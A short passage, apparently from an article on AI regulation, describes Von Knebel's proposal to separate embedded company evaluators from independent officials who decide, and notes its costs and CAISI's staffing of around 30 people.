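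Von Knebel thinks regulators can avoid both isolation and dependence by building their own expertise while learning from companies under safeguards. One way would be to separate the people who gather evidence from those who act on it. Evaluators would work inside the company for a limited time and record their findings. Officials with no ties to the company would then compare those findings with a second team's results and decide what to do. This would cost more and take longer, and the officials might miss what is hard to put in a report. It would also need many more people than the 30 or so at CAISI.
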